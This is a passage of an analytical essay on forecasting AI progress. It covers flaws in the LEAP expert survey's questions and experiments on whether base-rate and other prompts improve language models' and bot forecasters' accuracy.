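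The proof may not be enough for a "yes" by 2027. The question requires a credible report from the Clay institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. Mayland took this to mean that the institute must formally accept the solution, which under its rules requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On that reading, a solution from September 2026 can't count before autumn 2028. Mayland put the probability at only 2 percent for 2027, almost entirely because of these rules, and at 40 percent for 2030, mainly because of Hassabis's remark.

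The scores of the 2027 forecasts therefore depend more on how the question is read than on the mathematics. If the question resolves no, the experts' 10 percent forecast will have a Brier score of 0.02 and Mayland's 2 percent will score almost zero. If a looser reading gives a yes, the scores will be 1.62 and 1.92, although the forecasters' knowledge of AI would be the same.

Even 2030 isn't certain on the strict reading. The one prize already awarded came more than seven years after the solution. A similar delay would last until late 2033, though a computer-checked proof should take less time to verify.

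### A vote mistaken for a probability

LEAP's broadest question described three possible states of AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. With rapid progress, it can write prize-winning novels and finish years of research in days or weeks. In the first version of the LEAP paper, the average expert gave slow progress a 28 percent chance and rapid progress a 23 percent chance.

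The question had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, after another reader had raised it. Suppose Lin sees a 20 percent chance of progress so rapid that 90 percent of the panel will vote for "rapid", and an 80 percent chance of a world in which only 5 percent will. Her average expected vote is 22 percent, but the most likely result is 5 percent. Someone who is certain that the evidence will be ambiguous and that 22 percent will choose "rapid" could give the same answer as Lin while seeing no chance of clearly rapid progress.

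The Forecasting Research Institute changed the text to report that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It had already accepted a simpler criticism, that the original summary left out the words "best match".

The first critic also objected that even the slow scenario required impressive advances, such as household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and that the question offered no slower option. One of the LEAP researchers defended the design, arguing that forecasters who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some panelists had said that the slow scenario had already happened. This suggests that people disagree about what AI can do now as well as about where it is going, and answers to the question don't separate the two disagreements.

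### How the panel's views moved by mid-2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey repeated a question from the first one about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 means an impact comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly moved. Most individual changes were small, but 11 percent of participants lowered their forecast by more than one point.

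The survey also covered AGI, defined as AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that it existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, compared with 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039. This question also relies on the panel's future opinion, but respondents gave the probability of a majority directly, which avoids the confusion over the three scenarios. The institute hadn't asked this question before, so the impact scale is better evidence of how far opinions moved.

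AI progress soon exceeded some of the panel's near-term forecasts. In late 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14 percent in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, rising to 33 percent by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median forecast for 2026 implied about two. A reader noted that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

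The eighth survey asked respondents to forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The experts' forecast implies that the figure doubles about every seven months. A year earlier, Lifland and Jurkovic had estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, which would have given about 5.4 hours by December. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about one and a quarter doublings, which at seven months each would bring AI to eight hours in the second half of 2027. The experts' two forecasts are therefore consistent only if growth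 slows sharply after 2026.

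## Language models told to start from base rates

The Good Judgment Project taught base rates alongside other lessons, so nobody could tell how much the base rates contributed. Language models allow a cleaner test because a researcher can ask a model the same question twice, adding one sentence about base rates the second time. The first answer doesn't carry over, so only the added sentence changes. A person asked twice would remember their first forecast, and two groups of people always differ somewhat.

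These tests need questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, because otherwise the answers may be in that data. Telling the model to ignore them isn't enough, according to a 2026 Metaculus review of AI forecasting.

### Thirty-seven changes to a plain prompt

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of base rates in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. The team, which included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who had led the Good Judgment Project, gave 100 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions included whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024 and whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier. The models' training data ended no later than July 2024, and they had no access to news.

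The plain prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts each changed it or added to it. The base-rate prompt asked for "the historical frequency of similar events" and told the model to start there and adjust for the circumstances of the case. Another prompt told the model to think of several reference classes, estimate a rate for each and average the rates, giving more weight to the more informative classes. Lin did something similar in the invented benchmark question.

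The table shows how some of the prompts changed the average Brier score compared with the plain prompt. The scores use the 0 to 1 scale, and a negative change is an improvement.

| Instruction | Change, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | – | – | 13.4 points |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in a yes | −0.014 | −0.019 | 15.2 |
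| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | −0.016 | 15.9 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | −0.016 | 17.2 |
| Weigh several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 | 13.9 |
| Consider a similar past event | −0.002 | −0.007 | 16.0 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 | 19.9 |

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that prompting makes a negligible difference. The base-rate prompt improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016, or about 5 to 7 percent, given that the four models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. That gain is small, but so is the gain from training people, which Chang and colleagues put at 6 to 11 percent for the Good Judgment Project's courses.

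It is less clear that the gain was real. The main analysis found no significant gain. The simpler analysis did, even after a correction for the number of prompts tested (p = .036), but it treats the four models' answers to the same question as independent, which the main analysis does not. The paper gives the base-rate prompt's p-value in the main analysis as .25 before correction, but that figure seems to be already corrected, because the test statistic beside it (z = −2.07) corresponds to a p-value of about .04. If this had been the only prompt tested, the result would therefore have been borderline.

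Even if the gain was real, base rates may not have caused it. The instruction to reason step by step, with no mention of base rates, improved scores by the same amount. The plain prompt called for only a number, so any prompt that made the model write out reasoning first could have had an advantage. Similarly, in the Good Judgment Project's first year, a course without base rates helped people who worked alone as much as a course with them.

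The base-rate prompt also lowered the average forecast from 45.3 to 42.8 percent. Questions on forecasting sites resolve "no" more often than "yes", so lower forecasts tend to score better even if the model has found no useful reference class. If a third of these questions resolved "yes", subtracting 2.5 points from every forecast would improve the average score by about 0.005, half the gain in the main analysis.

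The prompt with several reference classes had no significant effect. But the margin of error on that estimate is about ±0.01, so the prompt could have helped as much as the base-rate prompt did.

A follow-up study on the same 100 questions combined some of the prompts and added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, two models that reason at length before answering. Telling models both to start from the base rate and to reason step by step made no difference in the main analysis (0.000). If the two instructions had helped for separate reasons, their gains should have added up.

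### Prompts that made forecasts worse

Bayesian reasoning means starting with a probability and revising it in proportion to the strength of each new piece of evidence. The Bayesian prompt was partly a base-rate prompt, because models were also asked to start from historical data or general knowledge. They were then asked to revise the probability after every further piece of information, all of which came from memory because they had no news. Their forecasts moved further from 50 percent and became less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of a Bayesian calculation without doing one. Metaculus also found that prompts with "Bayesian" in their description did badly in both rounds of its prompt experiments, though the samples were small.

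The follow-up study included a prompt written by superforecasters that resembles a search for cruxes. It tells the model to give its odds, think of two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely if true, give new odds for each, and then decide on a final forecast. The prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023, the only significant effect in the follow-up's main analysis. It never has the model estimate how likely the statements are, or what the odds would be if they were false. In the invented benchmark question, Ruth's forecast was 60 percent if the owners corrected the answer key and 20 percent if they didn't, and she gave a correction a 25 percent chance. If she had considered only the 60 percent, it could easily have pulled her overall forecast too high. The models' average forecast with this prompt was 50 percent, higher than any model's average across all the prompts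 in the follow-up. The result is therefore stronger evidence against incomplete conditional forecasts than against cruxes.

Other experiments also show that a prompt's wording can affect accuracy, but not reliably. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models given the same news articles forecast worse when the prompt was a piece of fiction. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, used software to search for better prompts. The new prompts clearly improved the forecasts of the small model GPT-4.1-nano, moderately improved those of GPT-4.1 and did not improve those of DeepSeek-R1. In a later live tournament, GPT-4.1 scored worse with the new prompt than with the old one.

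Extra reasoning helped more consistently. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models, with the same prompt but different amounts of reasoning. The version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs, but the eight results aren't quite independent because every pair answered the same questions.

Surveys of people who build forecasting bots, programs that collect news and ask one or more models for a forecast, also provide some correlational evidence. In a survey after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 40 percent of the 15 most successful bot makers said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7 percent of the lower half of prize winners. The difference is between about six bots and one, and people who calculate base rates may also be careful in other ways. The spring 2026 survey, *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, used only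 the 42 bots with at least 100 scored forecasts. Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots, and none was significantly correlated with accuracy after correcting for the number of tests.

### Moving a forecast when news arrives

A forecaster with a good starting point can still go wrong by misreading the news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared models' updates with those of the Metaculus crowd. They collected 1,613 pairs, each made up of a question and a related news item. Each model answered the question twice, first as if on the day it opened and then as if on the day of the news item, with the item's headline in the prompt. The researchers then checked whether the model's forecast had moved in the same direction as the crowd's, and by how much.

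In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the best model matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) 35 percent of the time and the worst 22 percent. Random guessing would match it a third of the time. When the researchers asked only for the direction, without probabilities, the best model reached 49 percent. These results are weaker than the paper suggests when it says that models often get the direction right but move too little. Giving the models every news item since the question opened, instead of just the latest, made the two larger reasoning models worse.

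The researchers also showed the models the crowd's own forecast for each date. This produced no measurable gain, and the two larger reasoning models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's slightly less often than before (31 percent for both, down from 35 and 34). This is surprising, because copying the crowd's number would have made their forecasts move with it.

Some of these failures probably come from the method. Models had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a move from 60 to 65 percent. The crowd had also seen everything that happened between the two dates, while the model usually saw one headline. Yuan and colleagues compared the models' forecasts with the crowd's rather than with what happened, so a model that read the news better than the crowd would have lost marks. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters.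 The results are weak evidence about whether a leading model in 2026 can use a human forecast.

Larger models that search for their own evidence do improve as news arrives. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 events from March to May 2026. Each model forecast an event on several past dates and could search only for news published by then. The average Brier score (on the 0 to 2 scale) fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without research tools, the average score stayed near 0.769, about what a forecaster would get by giving every possible outcome the same probability. Forecasts improved more on dates when there was more new evidence to find.

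Prices on the prediction market Polymarket improved from 0.597 to 0.438 over the same events, two and a half times as much. Traders may have had information that wasn't in the news archive. The selection of events also favoured the market a little, because the researchers kept an event only if its price had moved a lot or had moved, on balance, toward the true outcome.

### Two systems that begin with the outside view

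All three versions of the Forecast-Dojo prompt have a step headed "Set the outside view first". It tells the model to find the base rate for a suitable reference class and start from there. Later steps tell it to collect evidence, to move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies, and to ask what would have to be true for the forecast to be wrong. The prompts even give a formula for turning past counts into a probability. If an event happened k times in n years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next t years is

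1 − exp(−kt/n)

Applied to the Millennium Prize problems, the formula gives the 18 percent that many LEAP members' base rate implied.

Forecast-Dojo doesn't test this advice, because every prompt includes the outside-view step. The experiments varied the research tools and a notebook that carried the model's findings from one date to the next. However, the results show that the advice isn't enough. Without research tools, four of the 12 models scored worse than an even spread of probability across the outcomes, even though they were told to start from the outside view and avoid overconfidence. They might have done even worse without those instructions.

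Ye and colleagues could easily run the missing experiment by deleting the outside-view step, repeating the forecasts and comparing the scores. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.25 per forecast without research tools, so repeating all 3,188 of its forecasts would cost about $800. The value of base rates would be hard to show on Forecast-Dojo, though, because the researchers removed events that the market had treated as nearly certain. Base rates and the status quo probably do best on many of those events.

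*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaBet, a method built on Forecast-Dojo that uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for more accurate forecasts. Training improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on the Forecast-Dojo events. The prompts again put the outside view first, including the prompt for a rival method that AlphaBet beat. The main experiments varied the training and the evidence but not this step, so they also don't show whether starting with the outside view improves accuracy.

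One AlphaBet experiment helps separate judgment from information. The researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training, then had both versions of the model forecast from each set. Given the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better. Switching to the articles found after training, without changing the model, improved the score by only about 0.015. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities. The trained version also scored 0.035 better when given only the question. It may have learned better starting points or just become less overconfident.

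### People with an assistant

In an earlier experiment, *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and other colleagues studied people who forecast with help from a language model. The researchers told one version of the assistant to give good forecasting advice and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Metaculus summarises the result as a 24 to 28 percent gain in accuracy among 991 participants with a GPT-4 Turbo assistant.

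The assistant that neglected base rates helped people about as much as the good one, which suggests that respect for base rates wasn't the main source of the benefit. People may have benefited mostly from the model's general knowledge, or from having a second number to compare with their own, and they were free to ignore bad advice. However, the bad assistant was also overconfident, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either fault. One question also had an unusually large effect on the results, and without it the good assistant had a clearer lead.

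GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and newer models have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question on 99 questions. That gap could be due to chance, and a year earlier it was 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

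An assistant that helped amateurs in 2024 may therefore add little for a skilled forecaster, though a current one could add much more. Comparisons between people and models are also getting harder to interpret because professional forecasters use language models.

### What carries over to human groups and to AI

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to people. When people neglect base rates, it is often because the details of the case are vivid or because the project is their own, as with Kahneman's curriculum team. A model has no project of its own, and it may already use base rates without being told to, since its training data include a lot of writing about forecasting.

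The design of the tests carries over better to group forecasts. An organiser could randomly assign members to see only the question, the question with an instruction to start from a base rate, or the question with an instruction to write out their reasoning. The third condition is essential because the two instructions worked equally well with models.

Findings about combining human forecasts apply only partly to bots. In the spring tournament, teams of two to ten of the best bots did better against the professionals than the top bot did alone, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. Weak members can also hurt human groups. But bots often rely on the same few models and may share their mistakes, so averaging could help a human group more than a bot team of the same size.

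None of these experiments tested questions about AI separately, where a base rate from memory is especially risky. In the invented benchmark question, a model whose training data ended before the ten most recent benchmarks appeared would have data on only the other 40, of which 13 passed 90 percent within a year. Its base rate would be 33 percent, lower than both Ruth's 40 and Omar's 70. The model could fix this by searching for recent results, but only if it searched for new members of the reference class and not just for news about the benchmark in the question.

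The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots carries a similar risk. It includes a sentence saying that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The advice is sensible for most of the site's questions, but forecasters who expected little change on MATH and MMLU did badly. Metaculus could remove the sentence for half of its bots and compare the two groups' scores on questions about AI.
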